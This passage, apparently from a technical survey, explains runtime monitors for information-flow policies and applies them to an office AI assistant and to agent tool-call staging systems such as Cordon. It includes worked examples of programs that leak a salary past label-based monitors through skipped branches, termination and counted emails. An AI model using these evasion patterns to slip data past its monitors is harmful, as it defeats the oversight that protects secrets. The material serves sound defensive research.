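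Ligatti and colleagues recognised this limit in 2005. A monitor can pretend that an action has happened only if it can produce whatever the action would have returned. In their example, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then suppress the email if the program misuses the reply, because no reply will come unless the email was really sent. They added that some actions behave differently if delayed, and that a monitor may be unable to insert others because it lacks a secret key.

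Khoury and Hallé's *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2018) builds such limits into the theory by sorting actions into four groups, according to whether a monitor can insert them, block them, do both or only observe them. This extends Basin and colleagues' distinction between preventable and merely observable actions. To enforce a renewal property by holding actions back, the monitor must be able both to block and to insert them. Khoury and Hallé class sending an email as an action that a monitor can block but not insert. This is too strict for a tool call, at least once the agent has requested the email, because the request contains the address and the message and the monitor can carry it out later. The monitor cannot supply the recipient's answer in the meantime.

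Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, point out that edit automata cannot describe even a program that reads an input and prints it back, because the model does not include the results of actions. In their alternative, mandatory results automata, the program must wait for the result of each action before it attempts another. The monitor can alter the action on its way to the system and the result on its way back. For example, when a program asks for a directory listing, the monitor can pass on the request, receive the names *foo.txt* and *.hidden*, and return only the first. When a program asks to shut down the computer, the monitor can ask the user for confirmation first.

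Ligatti and Reddy place these monitors between truncation automata and edit automata in power. The monitors can change actions and results, but they cannot wait for the program to attempt several more actions before deciding about an earlier one. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) had already shown that they can enforce every safety policy and some others, including some liveness policies.

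The directory example shows how these monitors can enforce policies that are not safety properties. Traces in this model also record what the monitor does, and the policy requires the monitor to pass on every request for a listing. A trace that ends with the program's request therefore violates the policy, and the monitor repairs the violation by passing the request on. It can guarantee the repair because the monitor, not the program, takes the next step.

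Software that checks an agent's tool calls is in much the same position, so for some policies it only needs to insert an action. To enforce "eventually audits", the monitor could write an audit record itself before the assistant's first read. The assistant then gets the file immediately. This is effective enforcement by the same method as in the cable-car example, provided that a second record does no harm and the timing of the audit doesn't matter.

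### Staging an agent's tool calls

The monitor can still hold calls back if the agent can continue with a provisional result. When the assistant edits a document, the monitor can apply the edit to a private copy and use that copy for later reads. When the assistant asks to send an email, the monitor can save it as a draft, as long as nothing later in the task depends on a reply.

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built an agent system on this principle that treats a whole task as a transaction. In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads application logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and drafts a Slack message to colleagues. Cordon handles the steps as follows.

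1. The agent reads the logs and receives their real contents.
2. Cordon writes the note to a shadow copy of the workspace. The agent can read the note back, but nobody outside the transaction can see it.
3. Cordon places the Slack message in an outbox without sending it.
4. At the end, Cordon checks the reads, pending changes and pending messages together, including whether the message derives from the secret key.
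5. If the check succeeds, Cordon copies the note into the real workspace and sends the message. If not, it discards both. It can also hold an action until a person approves it.

This is close to the edit automaton for transactions, except that the reads and provisional writes do run, so the agent has results to work with. The delay also gives the monitor information it would lack at the time of a call. In one test, a cleanup command stayed inside the folder where the agent had permission to work, so a check on the command's location would have allowed it. The shadow copy showed that the command would delete more files than the policy allowed, and Cordon discarded the deletions.

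Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent caused the forbidden effect in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences prevented 14 and detected another five too late, while Cordon prevented all 45. However, the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon checks for, so the result is better evidence that the mechanism works as designed than of how often it would stop an unfamiliar attack.

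When a reviewer approved every request, Cordon moderately increased mean task time, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval. Mean task time fell to 23.6 seconds when the reviewer rejected risky requests, because those runs ended early. On samples from two standard benchmarks of ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

In 15 further trials, an agent made a harmful change that the system then had to undo. Cordon left no differences in the files, and the task could resume every time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the task could never resume. Git does not restore files it isn't tracking, and even a more thorough cleanup failed in three trials because it left file permissions altered.

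Cordon can give these guarantees only for tools whose effects it can observe and stage. It either blocks any other tool or records that the tool has crossed the boundary. Outward actions also have to wait until the transaction commits, so a task that needs a colleague's answer halfway through cannot be a single transaction. The agent must actually send the question before anyone can judge what it does with the answer. Ligatti and colleagues described this limit in 2005.

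*Atomix* (2026) describes a system that holds back emails and other irreversible effects. It tracks progress separately for each resource, so agents do not have to wait for one another in a shared outbox. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction that commits only if the task meets its required conditions, and otherwise reverses its effects or compensates for them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's actions.

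Delaying an action creates a problem because the world can change between the agent's decision and the moment the action takes effect. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and decides to put it into use. Before the agent acts, someone may add an audit note to the snapshot, or the snapshot may fail a new validation. Both events change the snapshot's version number. A monitor that blocks actions on any changed version would block this one in both cases, although only the failed validation makes it unsafe. To tell the cases apart, the monitor has to recheck the conditions for the action.

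### Undoing instead of waiting

A monitor might avoid the delay by letting an action take effect and reversing it if the run turns out badly. This is weaker than holding the action back, since the forbidden state exists for a while and others may react to it. It also works only if the action can be reversed. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how fully their effects can be undone. They put 333 in the most reversible class, which includes tools that only read data, and 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible. These ratings are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, he agreed with 75 of 148 and judged 67 tools harder to undo than the draft had indicated.

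Even a private file may be hard to restore safely. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, putting back a saved copy erased changes that someone else had made after the agent's edit. Merging the versions preserved those changes when they affected a different paragraph, but overlapping edits needed a separate decision. A saved copy doesn't help with messages to outsiders, because people who have read a message still know what it said even if the sender can delete it.

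## Why can no monitor that judges a single run enforce noninterference?

Suppose the owner of the office assistant drops "no send after read" and asks a monitor to enforce the rule's aim, that nobody can learn anything about a salary from the assistant's emails. A monitor that examines one run at a time cannot do this without also disrupting harmless programs, even if it can hold back, drop and insert actions. A leak is a difference between runs, and each run of a leaking program may also be a run of a program that leaks nothing.

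### Two definitions of noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the aim an exact form. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. They modelled a system as a state machine that takes commands from its users one at a time. Let *w* be a sequence of commands, each with the name of the user who gave it, and let view(*u*, *w*) be what user *u* sees after *w*. Write *w* ∖ *G* for the same sequence without the commands that members of group *G* gave. Then *G* does not interfere with *G′* when

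∀w, ∀u ∈ G′: view(u, w) = view(u, w ∖ G)

At the office, the payroll department enters salaries and outsiders receive the assistant's emails. Payroll does not interfere with the outsiders if every email is the same as it would have been without payroll's entries.

The definition also applies to a set of commands instead of a group of users. Goguen and Meseguer's example is the set of commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F. If these commands do not interfere with a user, and F did not exist at the start, the system must always report to that user that F does not exist, whatever anyone else has done with it.

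Later authors often compare two runs directly. Ngo, Massacci and colleagues (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs*, mark each input and output as secret or public, levels that the literature usually calls high and low. They consider deterministic programs, which always give the same outputs for the same inputs. Let *O* and *O′* be a program's outputs on the input sequences *I* and *I′*, and let pub(·) keep only the public items of a sequence. The program satisfies noninterference when

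∀I, I′: pub(I) = pub(I′) ⇒ pub(O) = pub(O′)

In words, two runs that differ only in their secret inputs must produce the same public outputs.

For deterministic programs, the two definitions are equivalent. Deleting the secret inputs from a run leaves its public inputs unchanged, so a program that passes the two-run test also passes the deletion test. Conversely, two runs with the same public inputs become the same sequence when we delete their secret inputs. If each run matches the result for that sequence, the two runs match each other.

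Someone still has to decide what counts as a public output. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a program that counts down from a secret number to zero and outputs nothing. The program satisfies noninterference if outsiders see only outputs. But an outsider who can time the program learns roughly how large the number was.

### Three programs

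No single run can satisfy or violate noninterference, so soundness and transparency have to apply to whole programs. A monitor is sound if every program satisfies noninterference when run under the monitor. It is transparent if every program that already satisfies noninterference produces the same outputs with the monitor as without it. Ngo and colleagues call these two requirements security and precision.

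Suppose the salary file contains one salary, either $50,000 or $150,000. Three versions of the assistant each read the file and then email a single digit to a colleague, perhaps to suggest a meeting time.

- *Three* always emails "3".
- *Four* always emails "4".
- *Leak* emails "3" if the salary is $150,000 and "4" if it is $50,000.

*Three* and *Four* satisfy noninterference, because each produces the same digit whatever the salary. *Leak* violates it, and a colleague who knows how *Leak* works can tell the salary from the digit. The table lists every combination of salary and digit and the programs that can produce it.

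| Salary read | Digit emailed | *Three* | *Four* | *Leak* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | "3" | yes | no | yes |
| $150,000 | "4" | no | yes | no |
| $50,000 | "3" | yes | no | no |
| $50,000 | "4" | no | yes | yes |

Suppose the monitor is transparent and sees everything in the run, including the salary. *Three* is harmless, so the monitor must let the assistant email "3" after reading $150,000. It must also allow "4" after $50,000, because *Four* is harmless. These are the only two runs of *Leak*. The first produces the same trace as *Three* and the second the same trace as *Four*, so the monitor allows both emails, and the digit reveals the salary to the colleague. A transparent monitor is therefore not sound.

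Stopping only one of the two runs doesn't help. If the monitor ends the run whenever the assistant tries to email "4" after reading $50,000, then *Leak* sends either "3" or nothing, and the colleague can infer the salary from the silence. The monitor also makes *Four* leak, because *Four* now sends "4" only when the salary is $150,000. More generally, *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) points out that shutting a system down cannot ensure privacy, because an attacker may learn something from the shutdown.

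### Why editing the run does not help

An edit automaton can wait until the assistant has finished and then release any sequence of actions. But its output depends only on the actions the program attempted, so we can treat any such monitor as a function *M* from traces to traces. Transparency for *Three* fixes the value of *M* on one of *Leak*'s traces, and transparency for *Four* fixes it on the other. More memory or computing power makes no difference, because each of *Leak*'s finished traces is identical to one from *Three* or *Four*. Random choices don't help either, since the monitor has to let the harmless runs through every time.

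Monitors that can alter the results of actions, like those of Ligatti and Reddy, need a separate argument. Such a monitor could report a salary of $50,000 whatever the file contained. *Leak* would then always email "4", while *Three* and *Four* would behave as before. For these three programs, the monitor would be sound and transparent.

A monitor that reports a false salary to the program would fail for harmless programs that have a legitimate use for the real one. Suppose one program emails "3" and then shows the salary from the file to the owner, who is allowed to see it. Another program emails "3" and then shows the owner $50,000, whatever the file contains. If the real salary is $150,000 and the monitor reports $50,000, both programs attempt exactly the same actions. The monitor would have to correct the figure for the first program but not for the second, and it cannot tell them apart.

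A transparent monitor must therefore give the program the real salary. It has to do so when the program tries to read the file, before the program has done anything that would distinguish it from *Leak*. So the monitor also gives *Leak* the real salary, and the original proof applies.

### Preventing leaks less exactly

A monitor can still prevent leaks if it gives up transparency. For example, enforcing "no send after read" stops *Leak* from emailing anything, but it also stops *Three* and *Four*. Schneider observed that monitors said to prevent information flow in fact enforce a policy stricter than the absence of leaks. The same is true of monitors that track which data derive from secrets.

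The proof also assumes that the monitor knows nothing about the program except the current trace. Someone who had read *Leak*'s code could refuse to run it. A mechanism that can also run copies of the program on other inputs has information that a single trace lacks. Ngo and colleagues proved that such a mechanism can enforce noninterference exactly for deterministic programs that answer every input in finite time. The impossibility result thus covers only monitors that see a single trace and must enforce noninterference exactly, changing leaking programs and no others.

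### Schneider's argument from subsets

Schneider argued instead from the fact that a property that holds for a set of runs also holds for every subset. In the set of all possible runs, every combination of values occurs, so observing one value reveals nothing about the others. But the subset of runs in which a variable *x* is correlated with another variable *y* may violate an information-flow policy. Such a policy is therefore not a property, and no monitor of Schneider's kind can enforce it exactly.

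For the proof, Schneider cited McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994). McLean's policy requires that any permitted public behavior be possible together with any permitted secret behavior. A system with every possible trace satisfies this trivially. A smaller system, with only the traces in which each secret input reappears as a public output one step later, violates the policy, although all its traces belong to the larger system. McLean credited Jim Gray with first pointing out to him that such policies are not properties of traces, though Gray's argument was different.

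The table of salaries and digits illustrates this argument. The four rows together describe an assistant that picks a digit at random, regardless of the salary, and removing the middle two rows leaves *Leak*.

However, the subset argument does not apply to the two-run definition. The random assistant already fails that test, since it may email "3" in one run and "4" in another on the same inputs. A program passes the two-run test if no two of its runs conflict, and removing runs cannot create a conflicting pair. Combining runs from different programs can create one. If a test on single runs accepted every run of *Three* and *Four*, it would accept all four rows of the table, and therefore both runs of *Leak*. So the two-run definition isn't a property either, but showing this requires the three programs.

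A property of single runs can closely approximate a policy on average response time, since one can measure the average over a long stretch of a single run. McLean doubted that information flow has an equally convenient approximation. He mentioned the possibility of calling a trace secure if knowing its public events does not help to determine its secret inputs. This would use techniques from Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that produces it. He thought this approach would sacrifice the simplicity that made such policies attractive.

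### Hyperproperties and 2-safety

A property corresponds to the set of traces that pass its test. Clarkson and Schneider defined a hyperproperty as a set of *sets* of traces. Each member is the complete behavior of one permitted system, so a system satisfies the hyperproperty if its set of traces is a member. The trace sets of *Three* and *Four* belong to the hyperproperty for noninterference, but that of *Leak* does not. Ordinary properties can also be expressed as hyperproperties. For example, the hyperproperty for "no send after read" contains every set made up only of traces that obey the rule.

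Clarkson and Schneider then generalised safety. They imagined an observer who can restart a system at will and so collects a finite set *M* of finite traces. Write M ≤ T if every trace in *M* is a prefix of some trace in *T*. A hyperproperty **H** is a safety hyperproperty when

∀T: T ∉ **H** ⇒ ∃M ≤ T: (∀T′: M ≤ T′ ⇒ T′ ∉ **H**)

This extends Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety from single traces to sets of traces. If a system violates the policy, some finite collection of observations shows the violation, and extending those runs or adding others cannot undo it.

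A hyperproperty is *k*-safety if *k* traces are always enough to show a violation. Ordinary safety properties are 1-safety. For a larger *k*, suppose a system splits a secret into *k* shares, and an attacker needs all of them to reconstruct it. The policy is that the system must never reveal all *k* shares across its runs. If each run reveals at most one share, it takes *k* runs to expose a violation.

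Noninterference for deterministic programs is 2-safety. *Leak* violates it, and the evidence is a pair of traces, one in which the assistant reads $150,000 and emails "3" and another in which it reads $50,000 and emails "4". Neither trace is evidence without the other. (The term "2-safety" comes from Terauchi and Aiken, who used it for properties that two finite traces can refute.)

Clarkson and Schneider also proved that a system satisfies a *k*-safety hyperproperty exactly when *k* copies of it, run side by side, satisfy a corresponding ordinary safety property. For noninterference, this property is that two copies that have received the same public inputs never give different public outputs. Methods for proving safety properties can therefore prove noninterference when applied to pairs of runs.

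Whether noninterference is a safety hyperproperty depends on how its definition treats programs that never finish. Suppose the assistant emails "3" if the salary is $50,000 and otherwise loops forever without sending anything. A colleague who knew that the email would never come could infer the salary. But at any finite time, the looping run might still send a "3" and match the other run. No finite pair of traces establishes a violation, so noninterference is not a safety hyperproperty if it also forbids leaks through termination. Many definitions permit such leaks. Ngo and colleagues instead exclude programs that can loop forever on a single input.

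### Noninterference as a formula

Linear temporal logic describes the order of events in a single trace, so it cannot express a comparison between runs. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues extended it to HyperLTL, which adds "for all traces" and "there exists a trace" and lets a formula refer to several traces at once. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, a survey of this field, expresses one form of noninterference as

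∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → **G** (o_π ↔ o_π′)

π and π′ stand for any two traces of the program, *l* is the public input at the start, *o* is the public output, and **G** means "at every step". If two traces start with the same public input, their public outputs must agree at every step. Secret inputs may differ, since they do not appear in the formula. This version is usually called observational determinism, because the program looks deterministic to anyone who sees only its public inputs and outputs.

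Some programs have to reveal part of a secret. A password checker, for example, must reveal whether the password entered was correct, which violates strict noninterference. Clarkson and colleagues handle this by adding a condition to the left side of the formula, so that it compares only runs that agree on whether the password was correct. An observer may then learn that fact but nothing more about the password.

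A monitor for such a formula needs several traces. Finkbeiner describes one that stores the traces of earlier runs and compares each new run with all of them. If *Leak* has emailed "3" after reading $150,000, this monitor can detect the conflict when a later run tries to email "4" after reading $50,000. But the first email was sent when the monitor had no earlier run to compare it with, and it has already revealed a salary to any colleague who knows how *Leak* works.

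### Policies that require other runs to exist

Observational determinism rejects the assistant that picks its digit at random, even though the digit does not depend on the salary. This makes the definition awkward for systems whose behavior varies for reasons unrelated to secrets, such as the order in which a scheduler runs their processes. It is also awkward for language-model assistants, which commonly choose their words partly at random.

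Generalized noninterference, introduced by McCullough, allows this variation. McLean's formulation requires that for any two traces *t₁* and *t₂* of a system, the system also has a trace *t₃* with the secret inputs of *t₁* and the public inputs and outputs of *t₂*. Whatever an outsider observes in *t₂* could also have happened with the secrets of *t₁*. The random assistant satisfies this policy because either digit can appear with either salary.

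Clarkson and Schneider illustrate the difficulty with a system that holds a secret bit *h* and may output 0, 1 or the value of *h*. The system complies with the policy because both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. If we remove every run in which the output differs from *h*, the remaining system always outputs its secret. If *t₁* is its run with *h* = 1, and *t₂* is its run with *h* = 0 and output 0, the policy requires a third run with *h* = 1 and output 0, which is one of the runs we removed.

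Every safety hyperproperty survives the removal of runs, so generalized noninterference cannot be one.

Even a compliant system may reveal a good deal about the secret, because the policy restricts only which outputs are possible, not how likely they are. Suppose the system chooses among its three options with equal probability. The output then equals the secret bit two times out of three, because both *h* and the constant that matches it give that value. An observer who sees a 1 has good reason to guess that *h* is 1. Probabilistic noninterference prevents this leak by requiring each public observation to have the same probability whatever the secret is.

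Violations of generalized noninterference are hard even to detect. Two traces are enough to show that *Leak* violates the two-run definition. But when a system seems to violate generalized noninterference, the missing run may not have happened yet. Clarkson and Schneider proved that any finite collection of traces is compatible with some compliant system, because one can always add the runs that the policy requires. They call hyperproperties with this feature liveness hyperproperties.

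Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, use a related policy, initial-state opacity, to explain the consequence for monitoring. This policy requires every run to look, to a public observer, like some run that started in a public state. A monitor that has found no match for a run cannot report a violation, because the next run may match it. The monitor also cannot declare the system compliant when every run so far has a match, because the next run may lack one. More generally, without further knowledge of the system, no monitor can reach a verdict on policies that combine "for all traces" with "there exists a trace" in this way.

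Checking a complete model of the system avoids this problem, because all its runs can then be compared. According to Finkbeiner's survey, generalized noninterference still takes more memory to check than observational determinism, growing polynomially with the size of the model rather than logarithmically. Each further switch between "for all" and "there exists" in a formula adds another exponential to the complexity.

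Chalupa and colleagues offer a way to monitor some of these policies without a complete model. Whoever writes the policy also supplies a generator, a function that constructs traces for the monitor's comparisons. For opacity, the generator must cover every run that could start in a public state, and it may include some that never occur. If no constructed trace matches the observed run, no real public run does either, so the monitor can report a violation without waiting for further runs. The report is reliable only if the generator omits no real public run, so whoever writes the generator must already know something about what the system can do.

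## Can a monitor prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule on each run?

A monitor can prevent leaks by enforcing a safety property that no leaking program satisfies. Schneider notes in a footnote that such a property implies the absence of information flow but is not equivalent to it, so it may also forbid runs that leak nothing.

"No send after read" is a blunt policy of this kind. A monitor can be more selective if it tracks where each piece of data came from. Whether the resulting rule implies noninterference depends on how the monitor treats the parts of a program that did not run.

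### Tracking data with labels

Suppose the monitor labels every value the office assistant handles as secret or public. To do this, it has to track more than tool calls, so it follows the assistant's program line by line. The statement *x* := *e* means "store the value of *e* in the variable *x*".

```
1  salary := read(salary file)
2  bonus := salary / 10
3  time := "3"
4  send(time)
5  send(bonus)
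```

| Line | What happens | Label of the value | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *salary* becomes 150,000 | secret, because it comes from the salary file | allows it |
| 2 | *bonus* becomes 15,000 | secret, because *salary* is | allows it |
| 3 | *time* becomes "3" | public, because the programmer wrote it into the code | allows it |
| 4 | the assistant tries to email "3" | public | allows it |
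| 5 | the assistant tries to email 15,000 | secret | blocks it |

"No send after read" would have stopped the harmless email in line 4.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave the general rules for combining labels. With two levels, a result is secret if anything that went into it is secret. She argued that consistency requires this, since a program that may not copy *a* into *c* could otherwise set *b* to zero and store *a* + *b* there. The rules also cover richer sets of labels. In a system with medical, financial and criminal records, a summary of someone's medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both.

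If the trace records the label on each email's contents, the monitor's rule becomes "no *send* of secret data". This is a safety property, like "no send after read". A security automaton can enforce it by using the current labels of all the variables as its state.

The labels still imply a comparison between runs, however, because labelling a value secret means that it might have been different if the salary had been different. The monitor records these labels during a single run instead of comparing several runs, so it prevents leaks only if the labels are accurate.

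### Branches on a secret

The labels in the table follow data only when the program copies it or computes with it. Denning called this explicit flow and contrasted it with implicit flow, which arises when a secret determines whether a statement runs at all. The assistant *Leak*, which emails "3" if the salary is $150,000 and "4" if it is $50,000, needs no explicit flow:

```
digit := "3"
if salary = 50,000 then digit := "4"
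send(digit)
```

Both digits are constants in the code, so both are public. Volpano (1999), in *Safety versus Secrecy*, studied a monitor that checks only explicit flows. Such a monitor enforces a safety property, but that property does not imply noninterference, because the monitor would allow both runs of *Leak*.

A monitor can label as secret everything the program assigns inside a branch on a secret, but this rule still misses some leaks. If the salary is $50,000, *digit* becomes a secret "4" and the monitor blocks the email. If the salary is $150,000, the program skips the assignment, so the monitor sees no event. *digit* keeps its public label, and the program emails the "3". Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues call a flow caused by not executing a branch a hidden implicit flow in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*.

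So far the repair has at least reduced the two different emails to one email and a silence. With one more variable, the program can get both emails past the monitor:

```
1  temp := 0
2  digit := "3"
3  if salary = 150,000 then temp := 1
4  if temp = 0 then digit := "4"
5  send(digit)
```

| Line | Salary $50,000 | Salary $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | *temp* is 0, *digit* is "3", both public | *temp* is 0, *digit* is "3", both public |
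| 3 | skipped, so *temp* stays 0 and public | *temp* becomes 1 and secret |
| 4 | the condition uses only public data, so *digit* becomes a public "4" | skipped, so *digit* stays a public "3" |
| 5 | sends "4" | sends "3" |

The monitor does detect the secret in the second run, but by line 5 only *temp* has a secret label, and the program never sends *temp*. Each skipped assignment hides half of the leak from the monitor. A program can repeat these steps to leak every bit of a longer secret. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014) warn in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* that naively adding changeable labels can open a high-bandwidth covert channel.

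### Variables with fixed levels

A monitor can close the gap by fixing every label in advance. Denning describes early systems that did this for whole processes. A process with secret clearance could read secret files but could never write to a public one. This stops both explicit and implicit flows without examining the program's structure, but it would bar the office assistant from ever sending ordinary email.

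Fenton (1974) fixed levels for individual variables instead, in an abstract computer called the Data Mark Machine. The machine keeps a level for the current context, which starts as public. When the program enters a branch, the machine saves the current level and raises the context to secret if the branch's condition is secret. It restores the saved level when the program leaves the branch. With public counted as lower than secret, the machine carries out *x* := *e* only if

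max(level(e), context) ≤ level(x)

Suppose the owner declares *temp* and *digit* public in the five-line version of *Leak*. When the salary is $150,000, the machine blocks the assignment to *temp* in line 3. If it then continues, *temp* is still 0 and the email contains "4", just as it does when the salary is $50,000. If the owner instead declares *temp* secret, the machine allows line 3 but blocks the assignment to *digit* in line 4, and the email always contains "3".

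Skipped assignments no longer leak secrets, because no run can change a public variable inside a branch on a secret. The public data is the same whether a run takes the branch or skips it. According to Denning, Fenton proved that when levels are fixed, a machine need not check for an implicit flow if no assignment takes place. Fenton did not connect this result with noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined eight years later.

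*From Dynamic to Static and Back* (Sabelfeld and Russo, 2009) compares a similar monitor, which stops the program at a forbidden assignment, with static analysis, which examines a program's code before it runs. Denning and Denning had proposed static analysis as an alternative to monitoring in 1977. Their analysis rejects a program if any assignment in the code breaks Fenton's condition, even if that assignment would never run. By the 1990s most researchers preferred static methods, arguing that a monitor that follows one path misses what the program could have done on the others.

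Sabelfeld and Russo proved that this worry is unfounded for fixed levels. Any program that passes the static analysis runs unchanged under the monitor. So do some programs that the analysis rejects, such as one that copies a secret into a public variable only if a number is greater than itself. Both methods guarantee termination-insensitive noninterference, which means that if two runs differ only in secret inputs and both finish, they end with the same public data.

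The guarantee applies only when both runs finish, so stopping a run can still reveal a secret. In the three-line version of *Leak* with *digit* declared public, the monitor stops the program if the salary is $50,000 and otherwise lets it send "3", so the colleague can infer from silence that the salary is $50,000. If a program sends several messages, one run's public messages may stop earlier than the other's, but the two are guaranteed to match up to that point.

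Sabelfeld and Russo argue that the remaining leak is slow. Without a monitor, a loop can copy out a secret bit by bit, in time proportional to the secret's length. Under the monitor, the first forbidden assignment ends the run, so a program has to guess. They cite a proof by Askarov and colleagues that an attacker cannot learn the whole secret in time polynomial in its length. This is reassuring for a cryptographic key but not for a salary. A program could send one email for each thousand dollars and attempt a forbidden assignment when it reaches the right figure. The monitor would stop the program there, and the colleague could learn the approximate salary by counting the emails. For salaries up to $200,000, this takes at most 200 emails.

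Sabelfeld and Russo report Boudol's later observation that the policy behind Fenton's machine is a safety property stronger than noninterference, which is the kind of policy Schneider's footnote describes. Such a policy can block harmless actions when a program reuses a variable. If the owner has declared *note* secret and the assistant stores the constant "3" in it, the policy forbids the assistant to email *note*, even though it no longer contains anything about a salary.

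### Variables whose level can change

Programs often reuse variables, so it is convenient to let each assignment set a new level:

level(x) := max(level(e), context)

This is the rule that failed on the five-line version of *Leak*. Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, made it safe with a check now known as no-sensitive-upgrade. Before each assignment, the monitor compares the context with the variable's *old* level and stops the program unless

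context ≤ level(x)

A public variable can still become secret, for instance when the assistant stores the salary in it, but not inside a branch whose condition depends on a secret.

When the salary is $50,000, the monitor lets the five-line program run to the end, and the assistant sends "4". When the salary is $150,000, line 3 would change the public variable *temp* inside a branch on the salary, so the monitor stops the run there, before the program can use *temp* to choose the digit. The colleague receives "4" or nothing, which termination-insensitive noninterference permits.

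The same check stops harmless runs. Austin and Flanagan, in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, give an example that translates to the office as follows:

```
temp := 0
if salary = 150,000 then temp := 1
send("3")
```

The program never uses *temp* again and, without the monitor, sends the same email whatever the salary. Under no-sensitive-upgrade, it sends the email if the salary is $50,000 but stops before sending it if the salary is $150,000. The monitor therefore interrupts a harmless program and introduces a leak, because the absence of the email now reveals information about the salary.

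Austin and Flanagan let more programs finish by adding a third label, "partially leaked", for data that contains secret information but might be labeled public in another run. In the example, *temp* gets this label at the assignment, and the program goes on to send "3". The monitor stops a program only when it is about to branch on partially leaked data or use it in a similarly sensitive way. It stops the five-line version of *Leak* at line 4.

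A programmer can avoid the stop by marking *temp* as secret just before line 4. The mark takes effect in every run, including the one in which *temp* still had a public label. Austin and Flanagan also showed how to infer these marks automatically: whenever a run would stop, the system inserts the missing mark into the code and continues. The program has no protection against leaks until the set of marks stops growing, so they suggest running it this way for a while before switching to the strict version.

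### What no purely dynamic monitor can do

Static analysis can also let a variable's level change. In a method by Hunt and Sands, each assignment sets the variable's level, and after a branch a variable counts as secret if either side could have made it secret. The harmless program above passes, since *temp* ends up secret but the email never depends on it. The five-line version of *Leak* fails, because line 3 makes *temp* secret whichever way the program goes, and line 4 then makes *digit* secret.

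Russo and Sabelfeld (2010), in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, proved that no sound, purely dynamic monitor with changeable labels can accept every program that this analysis accepts, although with fixed levels a monitor accepts every program that the static analysis does. They call a monitor purely dynamic if its decisions do not depend on code that the program has yet to reach or on code in branches it did not take.

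The proof needs only two edited versions of *Leak*. If we delete the assignment inside line 4, the program always emails "3". If we instead delete the assignment inside line 3, it always emails "4". The static analysis accepts both edited programs, so the monitor must not interfere with either.

- When the salary is $150,000, *Leak* takes exactly the same steps as the first edited program. They differ only inside line 4, which neither of them carries out. The monitor must therefore let *Leak* send "3".
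- When the salary is $50,000, *Leak* takes exactly the same steps as the second edited program, because they differ only inside line 3. The monitor must therefore let *Leak* send "4".

The edited programs behave like *Three* and *Four* in the proof that no monitor can enforce noninterference exactly. That proof required the monitor to leave every harmless program alone. Russo and Sabelfeld require this only for programs that a standard analysis can certify, but still no monitor can both meet that requirement and enforce noninterference. The programs in the proof contain no loops, so the result also holds if the policy forbids leaks through termination.

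A sound, purely dynamic monitor with changeable labels must therefore interfere with some programs that pass the static analysis. For example, if the salary is $150,000, Austin and Flanagan's no-sensitive-upgrade method stops the first edited program at line 3, and their method with three labels stops it at line 4. A monitor that didn't interfere with any such programs would let some leaks through. Russo and Sabelfeld used their result to find an error of this kind in a published analysis by Ørbæk, which accepted a program built on the same pattern as *Leak*.

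### Reading the branch that did not run

A monitor can recover the missing evidence by examining the code of the untaken branch. Schneider had left open how much power a mechanism gains from access to a program's code, and Russo and Sabelfeld's hybrid monitor is a partial answer. When the program branches on a secret, the monitor lists the variables that the untaken branch could have changed. When the program leaves the branch, the monitor labels those variables secret, along with any that the program changed in the branch it took.

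In the five-line version of *Leak*, the monitor now marks *temp* as secret after line 3 in both runs. Line 4 then branches on a secret, so the monitor marks *digit* as secret after it in both runs. The monitor blocks the email whatever the salary is, so the absence of an email reveals nothing about the salary. It does not interfere with either of the edited programs. Russo and Sabelfeld proved that the hybrid monitor guarantees termination-insensitive noninterference and accepts every program that the static analysis accepts.

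The hybrid monitor also accepts some runs of programs that the static analysis rejects. Suppose the assistant drafts a message containing the salary if a public setting is on, drafts "3" otherwise, and then emails the draft to the colleague. The static analysis rejects the program because the setting might be on. The hybrid monitor allows the email whenever the setting is off, because when a branch depends only on public data, the monitor only has to check the side that runs.

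The monitor can respond to a forbidden email by stopping the program, dropping the email or sending a default message, but the default message is not always safe. If the program sends an email only when the salary is $150,000, replacing that email with a default message still reveals the salary. Inside a branch on a secret, the monitor therefore has to drop the email or stop the program.

Even with access to the code, the monitor enforces a policy stricter than noninterference. If a program sets *digit* to "3" on both sides of a branch on the salary and then emails it, the email reveals nothing about the salary, yet the hybrid monitor blocks it. To accept every harmless program, the monitor would have to decide whether arbitrary pieces of code always produce the same result, which no algorithm can do. How much this matters depends on the programs people write. Russo and Sabelfeld left open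 how many useful programs pass the static analysis but fail under purely dynamic monitors, and how many do the reverse. They also pointed out that in a web browser, where code arrives while a page is running, analysing it on arrival may add more overhead than light monitoring.

### Labels for language-model agents

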